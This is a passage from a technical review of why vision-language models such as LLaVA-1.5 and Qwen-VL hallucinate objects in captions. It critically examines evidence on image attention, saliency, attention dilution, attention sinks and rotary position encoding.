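Their detector uses the logit lens to decode the three most attended image tokens, and flags an object if none of them decodes to its name or a close synonym. In LLaVA-1.5 it caught 80% of the hallucinated objects, and 79% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated, which was clearly better than SVAR. Both figures fell to about 70% in Qwen2-VL, where the logit lens gives meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. A failure to decode can therefore result from the limits of the method as well as from a mismatch between the image and the word.

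To learn why the model attended to these regions, Wang and colleagues covered the most attended patches and had the model describe the altered image. If the hallucinated object disappeared from the new caption, they classified the error as visual uncertainty, meaning the model had misidentified an ambiguous region. If the object remained, they classified the error as contextual prior, meaning the model had inferred the object from the scene. In LLaVA-1.5, visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual prior.

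In one example of contextual prior, the model described a microwave in a kitchen without one. Its attention fell on a region that correctly decoded to "vent", but it still wrote "microwave". When Wang and colleagues covered that region, attention moved elsewhere and the caption still mentioned a microwave.

The two-to-one ratio is less certain than the existence of the two kinds of error. Covering part of a picture can change the whole caption, including the words before the hallucinated object, so some objects may disappear by accident. Covering random patches of the same size would show how often this happens. A misread object may also stay in the caption because the ambiguous region is larger than the covered patches, so some errors classified as contextual prior may be visual.

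Wang and colleagues used this classification to design a remedy. Their method covers the image patches the model attended to for all the flagged objects. If an object still appears, the method mixes the word scores decoded from the most attended region into the model's own scores. In LLaVA-1.5, this reduced CHAIR-s from 49.8% to 26.8%. Covering patches alone reduced it to 34.2%, and using the decoded scores alone reduced it to 40.8%, so each step helps.

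The remedy worked best when the decoded scores completely replaced the model's own at the words in question, but the results can be odd. In a caption about a car park, two benches became two "Hinweis signs" ("Hinweis" is German for "notice"). On AMBER, the descriptions covered almost the same share of real objects, 51.2% compared with 51.0%, so the gain there did not come from naming fewer real objects.

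If the ratio is roughly right, most hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5 begin with a misreading of something in the picture. More attention to the same blurry patch might not help in these cases and could make the error more likely.

### The influence of the model's own words

On the usual account, a model that neglects the image relies too much on its own text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, found that earlier output tokens had less influence on hallucinated tokens than on correct ones. They measured this influence by saliency:

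$$S = \left| A \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} \right|$$

A is the matrix of attention weights in one head, L is the loss for the token in question, and ⊙ multiplies A and the gradient ∂L/∂A entry by entry. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An earlier token therefore has high saliency only if it receives attention and the prediction is sensitive to that attention. Zhang and colleagues then combined the heads and scaled each layer's matrix to a fixed overall size.

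They computed the saliency of the immediately preceding output token for about 12,000 tokens, which people had labelled as correct or hallucinated. The means were:

| Model | Correct tokens | Hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| InternVL | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The hallucination rate also fell steadily as saliency rose, from 68–76% in the lowest of ten bins to 18–28% in the highest. Even 18% seems too high for ordinary captions, where many words name no object, so the sample probably contains a higher share of hallucinated tokens than such captions do. The trend may be real, but we can't use these rates to estimate how often a low-saliency word in a typical caption is hallucinated.

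This result may still be compatible with the idea that hallucinated objects come from too much reliance on text, because the types of word differ. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the correct token is "wallpaper" after "striped", while the hallucinated token is "blue" at the start of a list of colours. A word that completes a familiar phrase depends heavily on the word before it and is usually correct. The name of a new object often follows "a" or "the", which gives little indication of what comes next. If a model adds a handbag because it has already mentioned a woman, the influence comes from "woman", perhaps ten words earlier, so the saliency of the preceding token doesn't measure it.

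The scaling also limits the conclusion. Low saliency for earlier output means that the influence came from elsewhere or was spread more thinly, so it does not show whether the image had more influence or less.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to show that low saliency causes hallucination. When they weakened the saliency of correct tokens in LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-s rose from 35.6% to 56.0%. However, 35.6% is the model's score with their remedy, part of which rejects candidate tokens with low saliency. The model scored 48.0% without the remedy, so much of the rise may come from undoing it.

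The other part of the remedy, which increases attention to the most recent output tokens by 15%, lowered CHAIR-s from 48.0% to 38.4% on its own. This suggests that attention to text is not harmful in itself. Doubling that attention instead, with both parts of the remedy active, raised CHAIR-s to 50.2%. Attention to recent words seems to help up to a point, perhaps because the model needs them to keep track of what it is describing.

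### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements differ in what they count and where:

| Source | Quantity | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Image attention share at object mentions | All | 0.1% to 9.7% lower when hallucinated |
| Fazli and colleagues | Image's fraction of relevancy | Traced through all | Lower when hallucinated |
| Li and colleagues | Hallucination rate among the 30% of tokens with least image attention | Averaged over layers | Higher than among the rest |
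| Wang and colleagues | Image attention at object words | 20 to 27 in LLaVA-1.5 | Similar for real and hallucinated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Saliency of the preceding output token | Scaled layer by layer | Lower when hallucinated |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of layers. If the model attends to the image as much for hallucinated objects as for real ones in layers 20 to 27, but slightly less in earlier layers, an average over all 32 layers will show a small gap, while a comparison of layers 20 to 27 alone will show none. SVAR's moderate success with layers 5 to 18 is consistent with this explanation.

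The result also depends on which words are compared. Object words receive far more image attention than other words, so comparing hallucinated objects with all other tokens could make attention to the image look unusually high for hallucinated objects. Long names add another problem. A model may write "handbag" as two tokens, and the second depends little on the image once the first is in place, so the average over both would be lower than the figure for the first alone.

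The evidence is consistent with a small difference in the amount of attention to the image between hallucinated and real objects, mostly outside the layers where the image dominates. It supports neither the claim that hallucinated objects appear because the model has almost stopped attending to the image nor the claim that the amount of attention is unrelated to hallucination.

### Position as a common cause

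Even the small difference may result from where the objects appear in the caption. Suppose a model's captions mention 100 objects, 60 early and 40 late. The image receives 20% of the attention at every early mention and 15% at every late one, whether the object is real or not. The model hallucinates 5% of the early objects and 25% of the late ones, because it names the obvious objects first.

| | Grounded | Hallucinated | Image attention share |
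|---|---|---|---|
| Early mentions | 57 | 3 | 20% |
| Late mentions | 30 | 10 | 15% |
| Average share | 18.3% | 16.2% | |

In this example, attention to the image has no effect on hallucination, and once we know an object's position in the text, attention does not help tell whether the object is hallucinated. Hallucinated objects still have about 12% less attention on average than real ones, a larger gap than Yang and colleagues found in any model. Low-attention mentions are also hallucinated five times as often as the others, which resembles Li and colleagues' result.

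A position-matched comparison would separate these possibilities. For each hallucinated object, researchers would find grounded objects that the same model named at about the same point in other captions of similar length, then compare attention to the image at the matched words, layer by layer. Only the first mention of each object should count, because the model can copy later mentions from its own text. Ideally, the words would also be the same, so that a hallucinated "handbag" is compared with a grounded "handbag".

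Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for saliency in one long description. A hallucinated token in the third sentence had lower saliency than correct tokens in the first and fourth. Position alone cannot explain the drop, because saliency was higher again in the fourth sentence. But a single caption with different words at each point is very little evidence.

If the gap disappeared after matching words by position, low attention would only indicate that a word comes late, whereas a remaining gap would mean that attention carries some information beyond position. The fading-attention explanation predicts that the gap would remain, because attention still varies among words at the same position, and those with less of it should be hallucinated more often.

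A remaining gap could have another cause. A small or blurry object may attract little attention and also be hard to identify, so poor visual evidence could explain both the low attention and the error.

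## Competition for attention as the text grows

Attention to the image could fall as the text grows because the weights in each attention head sum to one. The number of image tokens is fixed, so the image has to share that total with more text tokens after every word. Researchers call this effect dilution. It certainly happens, but the number of tokens alone explains only a small part of the measured falls in attention to the image.

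### The image's share as a fraction

For a single head and a single query, we can split the softmax's sum of exponentials into A for the image tokens, B for the fixed prompt, and T for the text generated so far. The image attention share is then

$$S = \frac{A}{A + B + T}$$

Exponentials are always positive, so every new token, even a comma, increases T. Yang and colleagues point out that the image's share of attention must therefore fall with each token if the query stays the same. Their remedy merges text entries to make T smaller.

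To see how fast the share falls, let w be the average exponential of the generated tokens. After t tokens, T equals wt:

$$S(t) = \frac{A}{A + B + wt}$$

At first, wt is small compared with A + B, so the share hardly changes. It reaches half its starting value when wt equals A + B. Once wt is much larger than A + B, the share is close to A/(wt), so it follows the 1/t law and halves when the text doubles in length.

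*Qwen Look Again* (2025) proves that attention to the image falls as the text grows, assuming that every token contributes roughly equal information. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives a similar result when the added tokens are video instead of text, with older frames taking attention away from recent ones. The loss depends on how many tokens the older frames add and how closely they resemble the current scene.

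### Why the number of tokens is not enough

Suppose a model receives 576 image tokens, as LLaVA-1.5 does, and 40 prompt tokens, all with an exponentiated attention score of 1. The image's share of attention starts at 576/616, or 93.5%. The table shows how this share falls as the model generates text, both when each new token's exponentiated score is 1 and when it is 10.

| Generated tokens | Share if w = 1 | Share if w = 10 |
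|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 80.4% | 35.6% |
| 200 | 70.6% | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 35.6% | 5.4% |
| 2,000 | 22.0% | 2.8% |

Even with w = 10, the 1/t law is a poor approximation for a short caption. Going from 100 to 200 tokens reduces the image's share of attention by 38%, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 almost halves it.

If all tokens had equal attention scores, 100 new tokens would reduce the image's share of attention by only 14% of its starting value. LLaVA-1.5's captions are about that long, but its measured share fell by at least 53%, and even a 53% fall would take about 700 tokens at equal scores. Equal scores would also give a starting share far above the measured one, which averaged 17.9% early in the caption across eight models.

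Assuming equal scores also predicts the wrong differences between models. InstructBLIP has only 32 image tokens, so new text should outnumber them quickly. With 40 prompt tokens and equal scores, 100 new tokens would reduce the image's share of attention by 58%, but it fell by only 26%. If the small number of image tokens explains this shallow decline, it must do so through their attention scores.

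The number of tokens alone therefore cannot explain the measured falls in the image's share of attention. The generated text must also score higher per token than the image. Only the ratio between the two scores matters, so the image's share would fall in the same way if the text's scores stayed constant while the image's dropped.

*When Language Overrules* (2025) proposes a measure of this imbalance, the Modality Dominance Index, which divides the average attention per text token by the average per non-text token. A value above 1 means that text receives more attention per token. In our example with w = 10, the index would be 7.4 rather than 10 after 100 tokens, because the text average includes the 40 low-scoring prompt tokens. To test the dilution argument, we would need the same ratio for the generated tokens alone.

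### An upper limit and a measured curve

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, turn the argument into a theorem. They assume that the number of image tokens, M, is fixed and that no score exceeds a maximum s_max, so A is at most β = M e^(s_max). They also assume that the average exponential of the text tokens never drops below a positive number μ, so t text tokens contribute at least μt. They do not separate the prompt from the generated text. It follows that

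$$S(t) \le \frac{\beta}{\beta + \mu t}$$

The proof is that the image's share of attention rises with the image's total and falls with the text's total, so the share is highest when the image's total is as large as possible and the text's total is as small as possible.

This upper limit can be too high to be useful. If the exponential for each of 576 image tokens could be as large as 100 times μ, the limit would be 99.8% after 100 text tokens and would fall to 50% only after 57,600. The theorem shows that the share must eventually become small if the assumptions continue to hold, but it hardly limits the share during an ordinary caption.

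Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe MSCOCO photographs for a blind painter in minute detail and to continue until it reached the token limit. On a logarithmic scale, the image's share of attention roughly followed the 1/t law. It fell most steeply in layers 8 to 27, from more than 10% to very little. In layers 0 to 7, it was less than 5% throughout.

Huang and colleagues also tracked the ratio of the text's total to the image's total. It grew linearly at first, as expected from dilution, then levelled off at nearly 100, an image share of just over 1%. If the average exponential of the text stayed above μ, the text's total would keep growing, so the theorem's assumptions cannot hold on the plateau. They treat the plateau as a separate phase in which the model in effect attends to a limited stretch of text.

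The high plateau has been attributed to length, since the text is typically far longer than the sequence of image tokens, but a large difference in attention scores is a more plausible explanation. If text and image tokens had equal scores, a text-to-image attention ratio of 100 would require 100 text tokens for every image token, or tens of thousands of text tokens for a picture with several hundred image tokens.

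The prompt may also have affected the curve. Huang and colleagues chose it so that the model would need the image at every step. But photographs contain no brushstrokes, and a model that runs out of visible details can continue only by repeating itself or inventing more. This repetition or invention might partly explain why its attention to the image falls.

### Changes in the query

The derivation keeps the query fixed, but the model computes a new one for every token. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this when they analyze their remedy, a memory module that gives the image a separate softmax. Each new query can change the scores of the image, the prompt and the earlier text.

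In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) studied eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. As the models reasoned about pictures, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined. Dilution alone would make the image's share of attention highest at the first token, so the early rise must come from changes in the attention scores. Yang and colleagues' measurements on captions showed no such rise, perhaps because a reasoned answer opens differently from a description.

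Dilution also predicts that the image and the fixed prompt lose attention in the same proportion, because their shares have the same denominator. In *RAVE*, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured attention to the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer separately. In Qwen2.5-VL's response to a mathematical problem, the image's share declined as the answer's share grew, while a noticeable amount of attention remained on the default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". If that prompt lost proportionally less than the image, the growing text cannot be the only cause of the image's decline. A single example could be unusual, so this would be worth checking over many responses.

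Dilution should leave the pattern of attention within the image unchanged. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes that changing one token's score preserves the ratios of attention among the others, and adding a token preserves them too. If a head gives a car three times as much attention as the road, it will still do so after any amount of dilution. Dilution within a head therefore cannot explain the more scattered attention that Li and colleagues found at hallucinated objects.

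### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a great deal of attention whatever they mean. They often fall on punctuation or blank parts of an image, according to *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025). *SAGE* (2026) explains sinks at the start of the text by the requirement that attention weights sum to one. A head must assign its leftover attention to some token, and the first tokens are available at every step.

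Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured attention while models processed a question, before they generated an answer. In the seven models where every layer can attend to the whole input, a single text token acted as a sink, receiving 40% to 65% of the attention from the question's tokens.

A sink in the prompt helps explain why the image's share is low from the start, but it also slows the relative decline. Suppose one of the 40 prompt tokens in our example is a sink that initially takes half of all attention. The image's share then starts at 46.8% and, with w = 10, falls to 25.8% after 100 generated tokens. This is a relative fall of 45%, compared with 62% without the sink, because the new text is smaller relative to A + B. With a large sink in the prompt, the generated text must therefore score even higher to produce the measured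 falls.

New sinks among the generated tokens could supply those high scores. If one token in twenty had an exponential of 181 and the others each had 1, the average would be 10. The text could then quickly dilute attention to the image, even though most of its tokens scored no higher than an image token.

*SAGE* reports that such sinks appear during generation and that 88.4% of hallucination errors occur within five steps after one. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the sinks are. If every sixth token were a sink, 83% of all tokens would fall within five steps after one, and about the same share of errors would be expected there by chance.

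Image tokens can also be sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that these sinks contribute much less to the model's internal representation than other image tokens, despite the attention they receive. In four models, Zhang and colleagues found that image sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output's magnitude because their value vectors are small.

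When Zhang and colleagues edited the keys of these image tokens to remove the sinks, most of the freed attention went to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The total share of attention on the image can therefore fall substantially with little effect on accuracy. Gemma-4 was an exception, because most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens and its image sinks carry information that the model uses.

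### Usable information and hallucinated objects

The model may still have the information it needs even if its attention to ordinary image tokens falls. Sammani and Deligiannis tested this by deleting all the image tokens' keys and values partway through an answer while keeping those of the text. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, in percent, on four benchmarks for deletions at different steps.

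| Benchmark | No deletion | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| LogicVista | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| MMStar | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 |

Deleting the image at step 50 lowered the model's score by 16.5 points on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about pictures, but deleting it at step 200 lowered the score by less than 2. By step 200, the model may have written down the relevant facts or stored them in the keys and values of its own text. Deleting the image at step 200 still lowered the larger Qwen3-VL-32B's LogicVista score by 5.6 points.

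The recovery is partly due to answers that end before the deletion. Sammani and Deligiannis report the average percentage of the prompt that they removed, counting zero for answers that had already ended or that became longer than without deletion. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HallusionBench, this was 53.5% at step 50 but only 1.3% at step 200, so the unchanged accuracy at step 200 is very weak evidence. On LogicVista, it was still 18.2% at step 200, so the deletion affected a substantial number of answers there.

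These results also may not apply to long descriptions. To solve a geometry problem, a model can extract a few measurements from the image and then work from the text it has already written. A model describing a street still needs the image, because it keeps introducing objects that its earlier text doesn't cover.

The formula for dilution also has no term for whether an object is in the picture, so for a given query and length of text, the image's share of attention is the same whether the model goes on to name a real truck or an absent handbag. Dilution could make errors more likely late in a caption, but something else, such as the language prior or an ambiguous patch of the image, would have to explain why the model adds a handbag and not a bicycle. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise questions whether low total attention to the image reliably indicates hallucination.

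## Distance from the image and rotary position encoding

For the growing text to reduce the image's share of attention as fast as it does, each generated token must score higher than each image token. Distance may be one reason, since the latest words of a caption are a few steps from the query, while the image may be hundreds of steps back. Most of these models encode position with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which is often said to lower scores over long distances. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE for ordinary language models.

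### How rotary encoding works

RoPE rotates the query and key vectors before taking their dot product, which would otherwise contain no information about where the two tokens are in the sequence.

Take a query and a key with only two numbers each, so that we can draw them as arrows on a page. RoPE turns each arrow by a fixed angle for every position in the sequence. If the angle is 20 degrees, it turns a query at position 5 by 100 degrees and a key at position 3 by 60. If both arrows had length 1 and originally pointed the same way, they are now 40 degrees apart, and their dot product is the cosine of 40 degrees, or 0.77. Moving both tokens ten places along turns each arrow by another 200 degrees, so they remain 40 degrees apart. A key at position 1 would be 80 degrees from the query and score only 0.17. In general,

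$$\text{score} = |q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (m-n)\,\theta\big)$$

Here m and n are the positions of the query and the key, θ is the rotation angle per position, and φ is the angle between the arrows before rotation. The positions matter only through the distance m − n.

Real queries and keys are longer, so RoPE splits them into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. For vectors of d numbers, Su and colleagues set the speed of pair p to

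$$\theta_p = 10000^{-2p/d}, \qquad p = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1$$

The fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and the slowest takes nearly 10,000 tokens to turn that far. The score is the sum of all the pairs' contributions. The table shows these contributions for three speeds when the arrows have length 1 and are aligned before rotation.

| Radians per token | Distance 1 | Distance 10 | Distance 100 | Distance 600 |
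|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fast pair's contribution swings between positive and negative, while the slowest pair's hardly changes over the length of a caption.

### A limit on the score

Su and colleagues argue that the total nevertheless tends to fall with distance, a property they call long-term decay. They treat each pair as a complex number and write h_p for the product of the query's pair and the conjugate of the key's. The score is the real part of a sum over the pairs. Rearranging that sum gives an upper limit on its size:

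$$\left|\sum_{p=0}^{d/2-1} h_p\, e^{\mathrm{i}(m-n)\theta_p}\right| \;\le\; \max_p |h_{p+1}-h_p| \,\sum_{j=1}^{d/2} |S_j|, \qquad S_j = \sum_{p=0}^{j-1} e^{\mathrm{i}(m-n)\theta_p}$$

The value after the last pair, h_{d/2}, is set to zero. S_j is the sum of j arrows of length 1, each turned by its own pair's angle. At distance zero, the arrows all point the same way, so |S_j| equals j. At longer distances, they point in different directions and partly cancel. The average of |S_j| therefore tends to fall with distance, and the limit on the score falls with it. Su and colleagues plot this average for distances up to about 250 tokens.

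But a lower limit does not necessarily mean a lower score. Suppose a head has 64 pairs and only the slowest one contributes, with h equal to 1. The score is 1 at distance zero and still 0.99 after 1,000 tokens. The limit at distance zero is 1 + 2 + … + 64, or 2,080, so it could fall a thousandfold and still be above the score.

The limit applies to the score's absolute value, so it restricts very negative scores as well as very positive ones. If a query and a key point in opposite directions, rotation can raise their score as the distance grows. For example, reversing the key in the table's fast pair would give a score of −0.54 at distance 1 and 1.00 at distance 600.

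### Rotary encoding in trained models

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that RoPE is useful because it makes attention decay with distance. They prove that for any nonzero query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. They construct it by rotating the key in advance so that RoPE's rotation at that distance realigns it with the query. They also prove that the expected score is zero at every distance if the entries of the query and the key are independent draws from a normal distribution. In their simulation, scores decayed when every entry was 1 but not when the entries were random.

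Barbero and colleagues also examined trained queries and keys, which are neither all ones nor random, by running Gemma 7B, a text model, on ten Shakespeare quotations. The slowest pairs had the largest average values in every layer, so they can contribute most to the score. Some heads in the first and last layers relied mainly on fast pairs, including one that attended to the previous token whatever it was. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these.

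If vision-language models work in the same way, a head that matches the word "dog" to a dog in the picture could rely on slow pairs and weaken very little over the length of a caption. With the usual speeds, about half of the pairs turn by less than one radian in 100 tokens. These findings are a good reason to doubt that decay is automatic, but they come from Gemma 7B, which does not receive images, and the size of a pair only sets an upper limit on its contribution.

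Shen, Yin and colleagues, in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, regard decay as desirable, but they report that RoPE does not reliably maintain it in texts longer than those used in training. They suggest the cause may be a high proportion of obtuse angles between queries and keys. A pair at an obtuse angle contributes negatively to the score, so further rotation can increase its contribution.

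### Two orderings of the same picture

To test whether distance from the image harms a trained vision-language model, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, trained two versions of LLaVA that differed only in how the image tokens were numbered. One used the usual order, row by row from the top left, which puts the bottom of the picture closest to the text. The other reversed the order, so the top was closest.

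They then cut 3,000 objects out of MSCOCO photographs and pasted each one onto a plain grey picture, at every position in a 12-by-12 grid. For each of the 144 positions, they asked both models whether the object was in the picture.

With the usual order, the model answered correctly about 38% of the time on average when the object was in the top row and 50% when it was in the ninth. Reversing the order improved accuracy at the top but reduced it at the bottom. In the top-left corner, the number of correct answers rose from 1,013 to 1,226 out of 3,000, and in the bottom-right corner it fell from 1,154 to 1,091.

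The order of the image tokens matters, but accuracy does not seem to fall smoothly with distance from the text. With the usual order, the bottom-right corner is closest to the text, yet the model did much worse there than in the ninth row. It also did worse in the centre of the seventh row (1,267 to 1,284 correct answers) than in parts of the more distant fourth row (up to 1,473). Objects at the edge may be harder to recognise for reasons other than distance.

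Besides distance, reversing the sequence changes which image tokens can gather information from the rest of the picture. Image tokens attend only to the image tokens before them, so the last ones can draw on the most. These are at the bottom of the picture in the usual order and at the top in the reversed order. This could produce the same shift in accuracy even if RoPE had no preference for nearby tokens.

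The test also did not measure hallucinated objects. Every pasted object was in the picture, so the correct answer was always "yes" and every error was a missed object. The experiment is good evidence that the order of image tokens affects which objects a model detects, but only indirect evidence about which objects it hallucinates.

### Ring-shaped positions

Xing and colleagues used these results to design concentric causal attention, which gives the outermost ring of image tokens the lowest position number, the next ring the following number, and so on to the centre. LLaVA-1.5's 24-by-24 grid then occupies 12 positions instead of 576. The method also changes the attention mask so that central tokens can attend to those nearer the edge. Because the model has to learn the new arrangement, they trained it from the beginning of LLaVA's two-stage training.

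On POPE's MSCOCO questions, average F1 rose from 79.7 to 85.5, but the baseline comes from an earlier paper and seems low. The ring model's 86.7 on the random version and 84.4 on the adversarial one are close to the 87.0 and 84.0 that Yang and colleagues measured for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. Most of the reported gain may therefore come from how the baseline was run.

The caption results are more useful because they cover two lengths. In the table, the limit is the maximum number of tokens in a caption. Each cell gives the CHAIR-s of the ordinary model, followed by that of the ring model.

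| Decoding | Limit of 64 tokens | Limit of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.0% to 18.2% | 46.2% to 43.0% |
| Beam search | 18.2% to 16.0% | 49.4% to 48.6% |

Object recall and caption length hardly changed under greedy decoding, so the improvement there does not come from shorter or less complete captions. Compared with short captions, the gain in long captions was about the same with greedy decoding and smaller with beam search. We would expect a clearly larger gain in long captions if the ring positions corrected a problem that got worse as the text grew. Most of the benefit seems to arise in the first 64 tokens.

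These differences are small. A gain of 3.2 points on 500 images is 16 captions, and Xing and colleagues report no error bars, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, it does not suggest that the method helps mainly late in a caption.

### Manhattan distances

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-LLaVA*, argue that the shape of the image sequence is a problem as well as its length. Numbering tokens row by row puts vertical neighbours 24 positions apart, although they are as close in the picture as horizontal neighbours. *MCA-LLaVA* instead numbers each token by its Manhattan distance from the nearest corner, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. The corners get 0 and the four central tokens get 11 + 11, or 22, so the image occupies 23 positions.

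This reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 47.0% to 38.0% and its CHAIR-i from 13.8% to 10.9%. Object recall stayed at 76.6%, and the average caption length fell only from 94.2 to 92.5. The larger LLaVA-1.5 improved by a similar amount, with CHAIR-s falling from 44.0% to 37.2%, but InternVL-7B improved by only 0.9 points.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models with other numberings, which make it possible to check whether short distances explain the gain.

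| Numbering | Positions used | CHAIR-s | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 576 | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Row by row, reversed | 576 | 48.1% | 75.2% |
| Rings | 12 | 43.0% | 80.4% |
| Manhattan, from the corners | 23 | 38.0% | 76.6% |
| Manhattan, from the centre | 23 | 50.8% | 74.9% |
| Manhattan, from the centre and corners | 12 | 52.4% | 81.9% |

The distance between image and text does not seem to be the main problem, because two of the four numberings with few positions made CHAIR-s worse than the ordinary numbering did. Numbering from the centre uses as many positions as numbering from the corners, yet their CHAIR-s scores differ by 12.8 points. The model with numbering from both the centre and the corners named more of the real objects, so its higher CHAIR-s may partly reflect fuller captions. Fuller captions do not explain the higher CHAIR-s of the model with numbering from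 the centre alone, because its recall fell.

The results seem to depend on which parts of the image share a position or come late in the sequence. Both successful numberings put the centre of the image closest to the text, and photographers tend to place important objects in the centre. The new attention mask may also contribute.

### High-resolution inputs

Distance should matter more in models that use many image tokens. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CoMemo*, studied this in a design based on InternVL2, which uses 256 tokens for an ordinary image. To capture more detail, the model can split the image into six tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole, for 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. If each token gets its own position, the start of the image is seven times as far from the text.

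Liu and colleagues argue that this weakens the image's influence during generation. But adding image tokens also adds terms to the softmax sum, which should raise the image's share of attention if the new tokens score about as high as the old ones. The net effect is therefore hard to predict from the number of tokens alone.

The encoding gives each token in a tile the same position as the matching part of the thumbnail, so all 1,792 tokens use only 256 positions. In a model with two billion parameters, this raised the average score on two long-generation benchmarks from 45.8 to 51.4. It lowered the score on text and chart reading tasks from 74.7 to 72.9, perhaps because tokens that share a position are harder to tell apart.

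CoMemo also has a separate memory path that lets the text attend to the image at regular intervals in the network. With this path, the shared positions raised the long-generation score from 49.6 to 52.8. A version that kept the two-dimensional layout without compressing the positions scored 51.9, achieving about 70% of that gain. As with the Manhattan numbering, the layout of the image seems to matter more than its distance from the text. None of these benchmarks measures hallucinated objects, so the results show only that position encoding affects the quality of long answers.

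### Disadvantage at the start and decline over time

Position encoding could affect attention to the image in two ways. It could reduce attention to some regions from the first generated word, because they are farther from the text than others. It could also reduce attention to the whole image as the text grows, because each new word is one step farther from it. Most of these experiments address only the first effect.

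The table shows the distances from the text to LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, leaving out the instruction for simplicity.

| Numbering | From the first text token | 100 tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 1 to 576 | 101 to 676 |
| Rings | 1 to 12 | 101 to 112 |
| Manhattan, from the corners | 1 to 23 | 101 to 123 |

The new numberings bring the image closer at the start, but the distance still grows by one with every token. If RoPE did impose a steady decay, these numberings might even make the decline in attention steeper, because the upper limit on the attention score falls fastest at short distances. Moving from 12 to 112 should lower that limit more than moving from 576 to 676. A lower CHAIR score with these numberings therefore does not show that attention to the image fades because of distance.

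### Keeping the distance constant

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Distance*, tested the effect of growing distance more directly. Their encoding, DIPE, uses ordinary positions when a text token attends to other text. When the token attends to the image, DIPE rotates the token's query as if the token came first in that stretch of text, so the thousandth word is as far from the image as the first. The model computes the two kinds of attention separately and combines them so that the attention weights sum to one.

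They trained models based on Qwen2.5-3B with and without DIPE and tested them on 19 benchmarks. They increased the distance between the image and the question by inserting about 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The extra tokens diluted attention in both models, so a difference between them should come from the encoding.

DIPE raised the average score in all three encodings they tried:

| Encoding | Without DIPE | With DIPE |
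|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| MRoPE | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| MRoPE-I | 46.5 | 48.5 |

MRoPE and MRoPE-I are the Qwen-VL family's versions of rotary position encoding for images. The largest benchmark gain was on POPE, where the score with MRoPE rose from 74.5 to 85.6.

Without the irrelevant text, DIPE made almost no difference to the MRoPE-I model, which averaged 51.5 without DIPE and 51.4 with it. Adding the 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text therefore lowered the ordinary model's average by about 5 points and the DIPE model's by about 2.9, so keeping the distance constant removed roughly two fifths of the loss. Attention to the image still fell with DIPE, though more slowly, and Chen and colleagues attribute this remaining decline to dilution.

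This is the best evidence that distance itself can reduce the use of an image, but long-term decay may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues treat the limit on the score as proof that attention must fall, but their result could also come from a lack of training on long distances. The training data came from LLaVA's collections, which probably contain few examples with thousands of tokens between an image and a question. DIPE keeps the distance within the range the model has learned to handle, so it could help even if the scores did not systematically fall with distance.

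The effect on captions is also uncertain. A detailed description is usually a few hundred tokens long, far fewer than the 8,000 in the main test. The inserted text was also irrelevant, whereas a caption carries information about the picture. The answers on these benchmarks are mostly short, and Chen and colleagues did not count hallucinated objects in long descriptions. A useful test would be to have models with and without DIPE write long captions for the same images, then compare attention and hallucinated objects at each position.

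### Models that use few positions for an image

The Qwen-VL models are a natural comparison because they already use few positions per image. MRoPE gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width, and rotates a separate part of the query and key by each. All tokens in an image share the same time number, and their height and width numbers are their coordinates in the grid. Each text token has the same number in all three places, and text after the image continues from the highest number in the image. A 24-by-24 grid therefore takes up 24 positions, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5.

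Attention to the image fell by more than half in all three Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested, even though the image takes up few positions in these models. It should have fallen much less if the decline were mainly due to the image occupying a long stretch of the sequence. InstructBLIP's few image tokens also take up few positions, but the Qwen results suggest that this is not why its decline was shallow.

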